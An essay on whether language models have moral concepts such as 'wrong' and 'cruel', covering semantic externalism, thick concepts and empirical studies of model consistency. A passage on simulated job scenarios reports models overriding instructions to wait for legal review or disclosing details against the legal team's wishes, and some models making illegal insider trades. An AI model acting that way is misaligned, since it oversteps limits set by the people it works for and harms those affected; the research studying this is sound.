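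Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept that if a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copies still refers to the poet, even though nobody meant to make the copies. They call this reference derivative, because it depends on text that an agent produced. New sentences can have derivative meaning too. A simple program that swapped one name for another might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. For its output to have meaning, the program needs the right causal connection to the words and structure of the original, but it doesn't need beliefs.

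Lederman and Mahowald discuss reference only for names, so their argument doesn't yet cover "wrong". If it did, it would show only that the model's word "wrong" means wrong, not that the model has the concept. A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare even though the photocopier has no concept of him.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, deliberately makes the same separation. He thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong theories to models. They have used theories of mental content, which explain how a thought comes to be about something, and he agrees with Butlin that training to predict text is not enough to satisfy these. But he thinks models do satisfy some theories of linguistic content, which explain how an utterance comes to have a meaning. His argument depends on the premise that an utterance can get its meaning from an existing language,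 without a matching state in the speaker's mind.

He works this out in two ways. One uses Gareth Evans's account of names, on which a community shares a body of information connected with each name. Some people, the producers, have dealt with the bearer of the name and can add to the information. Others, the consumers, only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a model is a consumer of every name it uses. (Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this requirement.)

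Grindrod's other version uses Ruth Millikan's view that words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers. On this view, a person says "wrong" partly because of what the word has been useful for. He thinks the same is true of a language model, because pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word. It isn't true of ants in the sand, or of a crude program that always picks the word most likely to follow the previous one.

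Evans's distinction between producers and consumers is hard to apply to "wrong". Producers of the name "Aristotle" could see and talk to Aristotle, which a model cannot do. But if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, people can know some moral truths just by understanding them, without first encountering wrongness. A model could then be a producer despite being cut off from the world. It would be only a consumer if it couldn't recognize any moral truths for itself, and whether it can is the question at issue.

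On Grindrod's account, a model's "wrong" could mean wrong with no thought behind it. That isn't enough for the argument about models, which infers a grasp of concepts from competent use of the words that express them. Burge's example of the patient doesn't support that inference, because the patient plainly has beliefs about his ailments already. His community helps to determine *which* beliefs they are, but it couldn't give beliefs to something that had none.

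Externalism is more useful for a model that already reasons to some extent with a representation it connects with "wrong". The word's history could make that representation about wrongness, even if some of the model's inferences are mistaken. The representation would then not have to play exactly the same role as the human concept, as long as it played enough of a role for the model to count as thinking with it.

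### Does "wrong" trace back to anything?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples come from a narrow class of words. "Peano" traces back to a man and "water" to a liquid. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" have histories too, but Baggio and Murphy think these lead back to concepts in people's minds, not to objects in the world. These concepts organise what people know, feel and do, and models lack the cognitive systems behind them. "Wrong" seems to belong with "democracy", since nobody ever pointed at wrongness and named it.

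Baggio and Murphy also explain why we might want a model's words to refer. If "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, we could say that the model's biography of Peano contained mistakes only under an interpretation that its readers supplied. Similarly, if a model's reply to a user includes the claim that there is nothing wrong with humiliating prisoners, it would be useful to be able to call that claim false.

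Koch argues that inheritance extends beyond names and chemicals to words such as "money" and "point guard". He draws on Sally Haslanger, who thinks a word can pick out any reasonably objective type, natural or social. People apply the word to some examples and extend it to other things of the same type. Parents also teach "wrong" with examples, such as hitting, snatching and lying, so the lack of a single object at the end of the chain doesn't settle whether a model can inherit the word's meaning.

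It is hard to say what makes another act the same type as examples like hitting and lying. For "water", another sample is the same type if it is the same liquid. But hitting and lying have little in common except that both are usually wrong and parents disapprove of both. If an act is the same type because it is also wrong, the examples help only someone who can already recognise wrongness. If it is the same type because parents also disapprove of it, "wrong" refers to being disapproved of rather than to being wrong.

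Even if examples did fix what "wrong" refers to, they would not guarantee that every fixed point is true. Kripke describes gold as the substance that *almost all* of the original samples share, which allows for a piece of fool's gold among them. If humiliation and the other acts that the fixed points call wrong were the samples for "wrong", most of them would have to be wrong, but any particular one might not be.

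Richard Boyd, a moral realist, proposed in 1988 that moral terms refer in much the same way as natural-kind terms. On his view, "wrong" refers to the property that causally regulates its use. Roughly, this means that the property tends, over time, to make what people say about wrongness approximately true of it. Suppose that people who approve of flogging see what it does to the victims and gradually change their minds, and that the same happens with many other practices. Their use of "wrong" would then be responding to whether acts meet or frustrate human needs, and the word would refer to a property of that kind. People could refer to this property without knowing what it was, as they referred to H₂O before they knew any chemistry.

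Boyd's view helps somewhat with Ostertag's problem about oxygen. A tank of pure oxygen doesn't lead people to say "water", so oxygen doesn't regulate the word merely by being present whenever H₂O is. In the same way, unpopularity might often accompany wrongness without regulating "wrong", if people eventually correct verdicts that were merely popular. Historians and psychologists would have to find out whether people do this, and they may find that people don't.

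Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are nonnaturalists, but they leave open whether the *property* of being wrong is natural. They insist only that the concept is not, and that the fixed points are true because of the nature of the concept. So they could perhaps accept Boyd's view that a natural property regulates the word, but they would have to deny that this property makes the fixed points true.

### Two communities and two models

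In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a well-known objection to Boyd with a case like Sinclair's two communities. People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth both use moral words to guide choice, but consequences regulate those words on Earth, while duties regulate them on Moral Twin Earth, perhaps because people there are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy. On Boyd's view, "wrong" then refers to different properties on the two planets.

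The result is plausible for "water" but implausible for "wrong". Visitors from Earth who learned that Twin Earth's rivers contain XYZ would have no reason to keep arguing with the locals about whether to call it "water". If they went to Moral Twin Earth and learned what regulates the use of "wrong" there, they would still think they disagreed with the locals about how to live.

Suppose developers train a separate model on each planet's texts. A dying man asks his nurse whether his estranged son has called. The son has not, and the nurse wonders whether to say that he has. The lie would comfort the man, and nobody would find out. She asks both models. The Earth model answers that the lie would not be wrong, and the Twin model answers that it would be.

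If causal regulation fixes what "wrong" refers to and training passes that reference on to models, both answers are true. The Earth model's answer means that the lie lacks one property, and the Twin model's answer means that it has a different one. Yet the nurse seems to have asked one question and received two conflicting answers, and she can't act on both. A defender of Boyd could say that the conflict is only practical, as when two people give her incompatible orders and neither order is false. But she wanted to know whether it would be wrong to lie, and an order doesn't answer that question.

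The models' apparent disagreement does not show that they share a concept. Two books can contradict each other even though neither believes anything. The disagreement may be entirely between the people who wrote the texts, so the case is evidence about what "wrong" means on the two planets and only indirectly about the models.

The case also doesn't refute the inheritance argument, which is about how a word's reference passes to a model, not what fixed it originally. If Boyd is wrong, something else must explain what the two communities' words have in common, and the obvious candidate is how people use them to guide choice. Perhaps this practical role makes both words refer to the same property, and both models could inherit that reference. But if non-cognitivists are right that moral words express desire-like attitudes, there may be no property to refer to, and a model can't acquire an attitude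 merely because its training text came from people who had it. Grindrod sets this kind of meaning aside, so his argument doesn't cover it.

Actual models are more like a third model, trained on the texts of both planets, than like either of these two. Mandelkern and Linzen say that models may well belong to many speech communities, given how varied their training data are. If different properties regulate "wrong" in different communities, it's unclear on Boyd's view which one the third model's word refers to. Perhaps the reference changes from one conversation to the next. When the model tells the nurse that the lie would comfort the man but would also deceive him, she will naturally take it to be weighing two considerations bearing on one question, but on Boyd's view it might be switching between two subjects.

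The fixed points wouldn't reveal any of this. The Earth model would call humiliating people for pleasure wrong because it causes suffering, and the Twin model would call it wrong because it violates the duty to respect others. They would give the same answer even if their words referred to different properties. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would add that both communities must accept a good many of the fixed points to have a morality at all. That limits how much the communities can differ, but they can accept all the fixed points and still disagree about the nurse.

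### Easy to have, easy to misunderstand

If a model inherits the meaning of "wrong" from human speakers, and its states play enough of a role in its reasoning to count as thoughts, then it has the concept. But it still might not judge that humiliating people for pleasure is wrong. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis but rejected the claim that arthritis affects only joints, which is about as good a candidate for a conceptual truth as any in medicine. If he could do that, a model could have the concept "wrong" and reject a fixed point.

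A model trained only on the writings of people who saw nothing wrong with mocking captives for fun would inherit their mistake along with their word "wrong", which they used in the ordinary sense. An externalist can say that this model is mistaken about morality. That is an advantage over Pock and colleagues' view, on which the model's answer would only reflect one of society's moral outlooks. But the model can make this mistake only because it can have the concept without seeing what follows from it. So the easier it is for a model to inherit "wrong", the less we can infer about its judgments from its having the concept.

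Burge's patient accepts correction, so one might add that a model has the concept of wrong only if it would give up its mistake when someone explained it. With arthritis, it is clear whose corrections to accept, because doctors know more about the disease than their patients do. No profession has that standing on what is wrong. A person who condemned slavery when everyone around her approved of it wasn't misusing the word, and deferring to her neighbours wouldn't have made her more competent with it. A model that always deferred to the majority would seem to use "wrong" for whatever most people condemn.

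Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say their view of concepts is compatible with externalism, and they allow that people can have concepts they grasp incompletely and inaccurately. This fits the rest of their view, since the nature of the concept "wrong" can make a fixed point true however a particular thinker understands that concept. If a model inherited the concept from people who mocked their captives, the claim about humiliation would still be true of the concept it had, and the model would show a conceptual deficiency by rejecting the claim.

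The fixed points can therefore be conceptual truths even if some thinkers who have the concept "wrong" reject them. The argument that models make fixed-point judgments automatically is harder to defend, because it assumes that anyone who *adequately* grasps the concepts in a conceptual truth can see that it is true. Inheritance might give a model the concept, but it doesn't make the model's grasp adequate. If we required an adequate grasp for having the concept, the word's history would no longer be enough to show that a model has it, and we would again have to examine how the model reasons.

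## Is "cruel" easier for a model to master than "wrong"?

A model may have to learn more to grasp some moral concepts adequately than others. If somebody says only that Dana did something wrong, a listener learns very little about what she did. She may have lied, stolen, or forgotten to feed a neighbour's cat. If somebody says that she did something cruel, the listener can conclude that someone probably suffered and that Dana either wanted this or didn't care. One might therefore expect a model trained on a great deal of text about suffering to master "cruel" more easily than "wrong".

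Philosophers call "cruel", "generous" and "rude" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate, and "wrong" and "good" thin terms because they mainly evaluate. The labels come from Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. Whether an act was cruel depends on what the person did and why, and its cruelty usually gives people a reason not to do the same. Williams thought thin concepts only guide action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, moral realists won't accept this contrast, since they think the world also determines which acts are wrong. But they can agree that calling an act cruel conveys more about it than calling it wrong does.

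### Does the concept have parts?

If a model learned only the descriptive part of "cruel", would it have half of the concept? Separabilists think that thick concepts have parts, so "cruel" might mean something like "bad for causing suffering with pleasure or indifference". Inseparabilists deny that thick concepts divide in this way. Kirchin argues in *Thick Evaluation* (2017) that thick concepts are just as evaluative as thin ones, only more specific. On his view, "cruel" relates to "bad" roughly as "scarlet" relates to "red", because scarlet is a kind of red, not red plus some colourless ingredient.

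Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a description alone can commit us to an evaluation. Someone who agrees that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect can't consistently deny that it was rude, and calling it rude condemns it. If Foot was right, a model that understood offence and respect could reach a condemnation without starting from an evaluative premise.

A common reply uses the word "lewd", whose evaluation many people reject. A woman can agree that a dance was an overt sexual display and see nothing bad about it. But she would be contradicting herself if that description entailed "lewd" and "lewd" entailed "bad". The reply isn't conclusive, because a word can apply to something even if a person refuses to use it. Someone who says "dried plum" because they dislike the word "prune" is still eating prunes. Similarly, the dance may have been lewd, and "lewd" may not entail "bad".

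### The outsider

In 1981, John McDowell imagined an outsider to a community that has its own word for some virtue. The outsider doesn't share the community's evaluative outlook and can't even imagine sharing it. McDowell thought this outsider couldn't apply the word to new cases as the insiders do. He concluded that no description settles what the word applies to, because the outsider could learn such a description and use it to apply the word. Williams allowed that an anthropologist could apply the word correctly without adopting the community's values, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that he thought she must at least "grasp imaginatively" their point.

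The outsider's failure would make sense if thick concepts were shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to have nothing in common that one could state without evaluating. Pulling the wings off a fly, inviting a lonely classmate to a party that doesn't exist, and telling a dying man that his children never loved him are all cruel. Margaret Little observed that we would struggle to say what cruel acts have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty. Causing suffering isn't enough to make an act cruel, since dentists cause it too. Causing excessive suffering is a better criterion, but how much suffering is excessive is partly a question of value.

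Our failure to find a description doesn't show that there isn't one. People used the word "water" long before anyone discovered that water is H₂O. Cruel acts might likewise share a pattern too complicated for anyone to have written down, and a network with billions of weights might find it.

The word "cruel" could be shapeless and still have separate descriptive and evaluative parts. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse a courageous act, roughly, as one that is good because the agent accepts harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm. This analysis separates evaluation from description, but an outsider who couldn't tell which goals were worth the risk still couldn't apply the word "courageous". So a model might need to evaluate to use a thick term correctly, even if separabilists are right about its meaning.

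### A model in the outsider's place

A model could plausibly be the outsider, since it has never experienced being teased as a child and may not care whether people suffer. If it still applies "cruel" reliably to new kinds of act, such as sending a widow cheerful birthday messages from her dead husband's account, there are three possible explanations.

One possibility is that cruel acts share a describable pattern, which models learn in training. Researchers could test this by removing every evaluative word from a set of descriptions, training a system to sort the acts into cruel and not cruel, and then giving it kinds of act that weren't in the set. If it agreed with human judges, that would be good evidence against shapelessness. The experiment would be difficult to run, because removing words like "mock", "bully" and "betray" might leave too little information for even the human judges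 to decide.

Or text might convey enough of the outlook for a model to predict what people would call cruel, as Williams's anthropologist does. People write about what they blamed, excused and regretted, and a model could base its predictions on this. It could presumably learn "blasphemous" in the same way, without any view about whether blasphemy is bad.

The remaining explanation is that the model has something like the outlook itself. It would treat a victim's suffering as counting against an act, and call the act cruel for that reason. We could distinguish this from the anthropologist's skill by comparing "cruel" with "blasphemous" in tasks where nobody uses either word or asks for a moral opinion. If a model asked to plan a surprise party avoided humiliating the guest of honour, but ignored blasphemy unless the guests were devout, it would be doing more with "cruel" than predicting how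 others use it. Whether an outlook also requires motivation depends on the dispute about practical role.

Looking inside a model could also help. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 small open models 227 pairs of short phrases, such as one pair in which somebody either comforts or mocks a crying child. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words, and the researchers looked for the heads whose output changed the models' moral answers. The same heads mattered about as much for judgments of manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Removing them reduced the models' preference for the better phrase in a pair by a fifth to a quarter.

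The models also represented which kind of standard applied. When a prompt asked what a phrase was a matter of, 81 to 92 per cent of the time they gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the information about the standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent. So these models seem to keep the verdict largely separate from the standard, which is a little like what separabilists would expect. But "this is a moral matter" is much less specific than the description that "cruel" conveys. And when the prompt didn't include the word "morally", the heads mattered just as much for phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person. The heads may therefore register how things go for people rather than whether anyone has behaved badly.

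The study didn't test how models apply "cruel" to new cases, but researchers could use its method to do so. They could switch off the evaluation heads and check whether a model still distinguishes cruel acts from merely painful ones. If it did, it would be more plausible that the model follows a describable pattern in applying the word. If it didn't, evaluation would seem to help the model apply the word, though the model might be attributing that evaluation to other people.

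### "Cruel, but I'm not saying anything negative"

Experiments using the cancellation test provide some evidence on whether the evaluation is part of what "cruel" means for human speakers. "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that Zoe left some, but speakers can add that they don't mean to say so. They can't say that Tom is a bachelor and add that they don't mean he is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

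Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, applied this test to six negative and six positive thick terms. They divided 779 native English speakers into seven groups. One group, for instance, read about a speaker who called Amy's behaviour cruel but denied that this was saying anything negative about it. Other groups read about Amy's character or read comparison sentences without thick terms. Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

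| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation (the chocolate is good value, so we should buy it) | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that the words usually carry ("some", so not all) | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick term | 5.98 for behaviour, 6.22 for character |
| The evaluation in a negative thick term | 7.29 for behaviour, 7.21 for character |
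| Part of a word's meaning ("couch", so furniture) | 7.33 |

"Cruel" had the highest rating of all the thick terms, 8.05 for behaviour and 7.88 for character. That is close to the 8.07 for denying that a couch is furniture. "Honest" had the lowest, at 5.12 and 5.57.

Existing theories of thick concepts hadn't predicted the difference between positive and negative terms. Willemsen and Reuter did predict it, and they had already found it in a smaller experiment. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020) reports that experiment and considers three explanations. Participants thought the positive terms were more intense, so the difference isn't due to negative terms evaluating more strongly. People may find it easier to imagine someone being too honest than too cruel, but the difference remained in a task designed to make them less likely to think of such cases. Participants did agree more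 strongly that a speaker who means nothing negative shouldn't use a negative word, so some of the high rating for "cruel" may reflect disapproval of people who make an accusation and then take it back.

The results count against the view that the evaluation is only a suggestion, like the one about the cookies. They don't show that it is part of the meaning, because it could be a presupposition, which speakers can't easily cancel either. Someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" takes it for granted that they joined, and someone who uses "cruel" might similarly take it for granted that such acts are bad.

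No published study seems to have given this test to a language model. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, don't rate sentences, so the test wouldn't work on them in this form. But text contains clues about which words are evaluative. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, found that "truly" and "really" often emphasise the evaluative side of an adjective, and used this to separate adjectives like "courageous" from descriptive ones like "narrow".

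The closest test of models is about what ordinary remarks imply. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 remarks that imply something, each followed by another that weakens or withdraws the implication. They measured whether a model gave the implied claim a lower probability after the second remark. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising some kinds of implication, but models struggled to beat chance on examples from natural conversation. Models also often identified the implied claim without seeing the remark that implied it, so they may have been relying on what is usually true.

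The same problem could affect a test of "cruel". A model might call Amy's critic inconsistent only because cruelty and badness usually go together in text. The test would therefore need a word like "sunny", which has positive associations but only describes the weather. A model that objected just as strongly to "It was sunny, but I'm not saying anything positive about the weather" would be responding to the association.

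### How thin is "wrong"?

"Wrong" may have more descriptive content than the contrast with "cruel" suggests. According to *Is moral a dirty word*, Foot pointed out that a rule against treading on the lines between paving stones wouldn't be a moral principle, even if someone always followed it and expected others to do the same. She suggested that moral principles have to be serious and concern human good and harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes her similar example of a man who thinks it is his duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. Without some special background, it is hard to see what he could mean by calling this good.

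Cuneo and Shafer-Landau follow Foot in holding that "wrong" has descriptive limits, which makes it more like a thick term than many philosophers suppose. One can accept this without accepting the fixed points. For example, if "ought" implies "can", then even "ought" has a descriptive limit, because it applies only to what people can do. Samuel Scheffler suggested that thickness comes in degrees, with words such as "fair" and "consent" somewhere between "cruel" and "wrong".

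If "wrong" has limits of this kind, text can teach a model more about it than the label "thin" suggests. The model could learn that lying and hitting are the kinds of act that can be wrong, while stepping on lines is not. But Foot's paving-stone example gives the fixed points only limited support. The people in Evers and Streumer's example who condemn *stopping* recreational slaughter are making a serious judgment about something that affects human good and harm. The limits on "wrong" exclude that judgment only if they require harm to count *against* an act, and that requirement is already close to a fixed point.

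### From "cruel" to "wrong"

A model needs little more than the meanings of "torture" (deliberately causing severe pain) and "for fun" (with enjoyment) to conclude that torturing people for fun is cruel. To conclude from this that torturing people for fun is wrong, it also needs the premise that cruel acts are pro tanto wrong.

The cancellation results don't establish that premise. Participants thought that a speaker who calls an act cruel says something *negative* about it, but something can be bad without being wrong, like a drought or a dull speech. In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Willemsen describes a follow-up in which she and Judith Martens had a speaker say that what Jim did was cruel, but that she wasn't saying he should have acted differently. For every thick term they tested, the contradiction ratings were below the midpoint and below those for ordinary suggestions.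 This makes sense if we imagine that Jim told his brother, in the harshest terms, that drinking had ended his brother's marriage, and that nothing gentler would have made his brother stop drinking. The premise could still be true, since an act can be pro tanto wrong even if the agent shouldn't have acted differently.

On the inferential account of "cruel", anyone who calls an act cruel is committed to there being a reason against it. If that reason is moral, the premise that cruelty counts morally against an act is part of the concept. To master "cruel", a model must then treat an act's cruelty as a moral reason against it, as well as apply the word to the same acts as everyone else.

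An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is wrong, faces a similar choice about torture. If the evaluation in "cruel" comes only from how people use the word, he can agree that torture is cruel, apply the word exactly as others do, and still deny that it is wrong. If an act has to be morally bad to be cruel, he must deny that anything is cruel, much as someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint might deny that anybody is chaste. So if a model can master "cruel" by learning only the description, "cruel" is easier than "wrong", but mastering it doesn't give the model any moral judgments. If the model must also learn the moral evaluation, it has to learn from somewhere that suffering inflicted for fun counts morally against an act, which is what made "wrong" difficult.

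## Do models apply moral terms consistently?

Every theory of concepts allows people to make mistakes. Someone can have a concept and misapply it often, but not if they use it in a thoroughly arbitrary way. A man who thinks it is never wrong to lie to foreigners is mistaken, but he has the concept "wrong", since he condemns other lies and the ones he excuses follow a pattern. Suppose instead that he called a lie wrong when he read about it in a letter and fine when he read about it in an email, and did the same with thefts and beatings. We would eventually stop looking for a moral theory behind his judgments and conclude that his word "wrong" expressed no view about these acts.

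A model could be inconsistent in several ways. It could explain a word correctly and then misapply it. Its verdict could change when someone rewords a case without changing anything morally relevant, or lists the same two options in a different order. Its comparisons could also be circular, for example if it judged lying worse than rudeness, rudeness worse than lateness, and lateness worse than lying. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a single pair of conflicting answers is weak evidence of inconsistency. Researchers have to ask the same question many times, or measure the probability that the model gives each answer.

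### Defining a concept and using it

If someone can define a haiku correctly, we assume she can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) why this assumption is reasonable for people but may not be for models. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define haikus wrongly and make the same mistake when writing them. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the misunderstandings people actually have.

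More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives 1 to every string it counts as valid, such as a definition or an example, and 0 to the rest. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which:

for every f in F, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Models may interpret a concept in ways no human would, so a model could correctly answer every question that would show understanding in a human and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

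The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The classification rate of 0.55 means that about 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that a model guessing at random, which would get half the answers wrong, would score 1.

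The models also gave inconsistent answers. GPT-4o explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme. In a separate test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2 per cent, so language models are not inherently this inconsistent.

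Some of these failures may have little to do with understanding. A model receives text as tokens rather than sounds, so it might have the concept of rhyme and still be bad at finding rhymes. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they don't report how people did on the same tasks. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

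None of the 32 concepts was moral, and the test would be difficult to adapt to "wrong" because most people use the word competently without being able to define it, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. "Cruel" would suit the test better. Researchers could ask a model what makes an act cruel, then check whether it follows its own answer when judging a dentist who regrets causing pain and one who enjoys it.

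The idea of a keystone is still useful when applied to the moral fixed points. If a new neighbour sincerely condemns humiliating people for pleasure, torturing them over an inconvenience and ignoring them in distress, we can safely assume that she uses "wrong" much as we do, because people like the soldier who uses "wrong" for whatever his commander forbids are rare. We can't assume that models like him are rare, so the same answers from a model are weaker evidence that it uses "wrong" as we do.

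*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, citing earlier work, describes a "moral hypocrisy" in which models' concrete judgments don't always match the abstract principles they endorse. This is the closest moral counterpart to the gap between definition and use, but it is easier to excuse than failing to recognise one's own rhyme, because someone who values loyalty may approve of a particular betrayal that saved a life.

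### Changing the words

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses are highly sensitive to small changes that shouldn't affect a moral judgment, such as relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options had biased the results.

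The problem persists in newer models. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but waiting will probably let the chemicals spread. In the second, it has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it works for a financial service, and a customer asks a direct question about data policy that it has been told to answer with a link.

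Each scenario had five paraphrases that kept every morally relevant detail and every number the same, and each version was run 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing at least one scenario changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

When a model nearly always acts on one description of the leak and nearly never on another, the wording is determining its choice, even though the wording is no reason to do anything. Indecision doesn't explain this pattern. Both options in these scenarios are defensible, but someone who was undecided about the leak should be about equally undecided however we described it. The result is only indirect evidence about how models use the word "wrong", because Libert and colleagues recorded what the models did, and a model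 can act against its own moral judgment.

The models responded more sensibly to changes that did matter. Libert and colleagues raised the stakes in five steps, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They then scored each model by dividing the net change in its behaviour by its total movement up and down. A model that intervenes 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time as the stakes rise scores 1, because both figures are 80 points. A model that intervenes 10, 60, 20, 70 and 90 per cent of the time scores 0.5, because its net change is still 80 points but its total movement is 160. After a correction for chance variation, the score was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Some models scored highly because their behaviour didn't change at all, but others changed in the right direction. For example, Claude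 Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when the plan added a trivial fee, and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half of the customer's pension.

The models' choices depended on morally relevant facts and also, sometimes heavily, on irrelevant ones. People's choices also depend on both, though a difference of 99 points would be remarkable in a person.

Cases with a clear answer bear more directly on the fixed points. Libert and colleagues also wrote versions of the scenarios in which everyone affected and everyone in authority wanted the same thing. GPT-5.4 had been erratic in the dilemma about data policy, but it reliably chose the agreed option when there was one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse. It still chose to give details to the customer even after the legal team said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the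 policy online.

In an older scenario about insider trading, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 almost never made the illegal trade, at every level of randomness the researchers allowed in word choice. Mistral Small made it in 59 to 76 per cent of runs. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from about 5 per cent to 53 per cent as the randomness increased. Some models therefore behave consistently when an act is plainly prohibited, although this may be because they were trained to refuse illegal requests.

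Other research suggests that models' moral judgments can be unstable even in clear cases. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, mention a finding by Shaw and colleagues (2026) that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, including in scenarios with little ambiguity. They also cite a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which reported amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions. Such a shift is more serious if it reverses the verdict. A model that moves from "extremely wrong" to "very wrong" after reading an unrelated sad story still recognises that the act is wrong, but if it moves from "wrong" to "fine", it is much harder to say that it has a stable grasp of the concept.

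### Which is worse?

Suppose a model compares three possible military strikes. The first would make civilians watch soldiers die, the second would destroy an ally's tank, and the third would ruin a religious site. The model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. Even if it defends each judgment eloquently, we cannot give the strikes numbers that represent how wrong it judges them to be, because the first strike's number would have to be greater than itself.

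In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain why a ranking has to be transitive with the example that if x is at least as wrong as y, and y is at least as wrong as z, then x is at least as wrong as z. They tested five models on short descriptions of seven kinds of moral violation, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. For each of the 21 possible pairs of kinds, the models had to say which situation was morally worse. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices, 12 for each model.

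A weak ranking fits a set if, in every pair, the model gives the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50 per cent. Such a ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. When Wasson and colleagues raised the threshold to 90 per cent, a ranking fitted only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. They also considered whether a model might be switching among several rankings, as a person might when her mood changes. That explanation fitted 13 sets.

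Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven items make 21 pairs, and there are about 2.1 million ways to pick one option in each pair as worse. Only 5,040 of these form a ranking of the seven items, so a model that chose at random would produce a ranking about once in 416 attempts.

A ranking doesn't always reflect a view about what is worse, though. If the researchers listed the violations in a constant order, a model that always chose the first situation would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse that ranking. Something like this may have happened with Grok. In one set it ranked physical harm worst, but when the researchers reversed the order it ranked physical harm second from last, and most of the other violations moved to the opposite end too.

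Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model at each level of severity. Reversing the order changed the ranking or which choices failed to fit one in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, gave consistent results in only three of its six comparisons.

Averaging each model's answers over severity and order hid these differences. Four of the five models then had a neat ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but these average rankings matched none of the individual sets. So a report that a model "cares most about preventing harm" may describe an average that guided none of its choices.

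The study has important limits because Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities of the first token in each answer and switched off the models' reasoning. A test that gave people no time to think before saying which of two wrongs was worse would be a poor one. Reasoning might make the models' rankings more stable, but Wasson and colleagues did not test this. They also note that the order of presentation affects people's moral judgments, and that it is still unclear whether it affects models more.

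### Noticing what matters

Most moral tests are made easier by leaving out irrelevant details and describing the rest in words such as "steal" and "lie", which already suggest a moral judgment. Outside tests, a model has to pick out the morally important details itself. A model that can apply "wrong" only when the description already points to that answer has a rather limited ability to use the concept.

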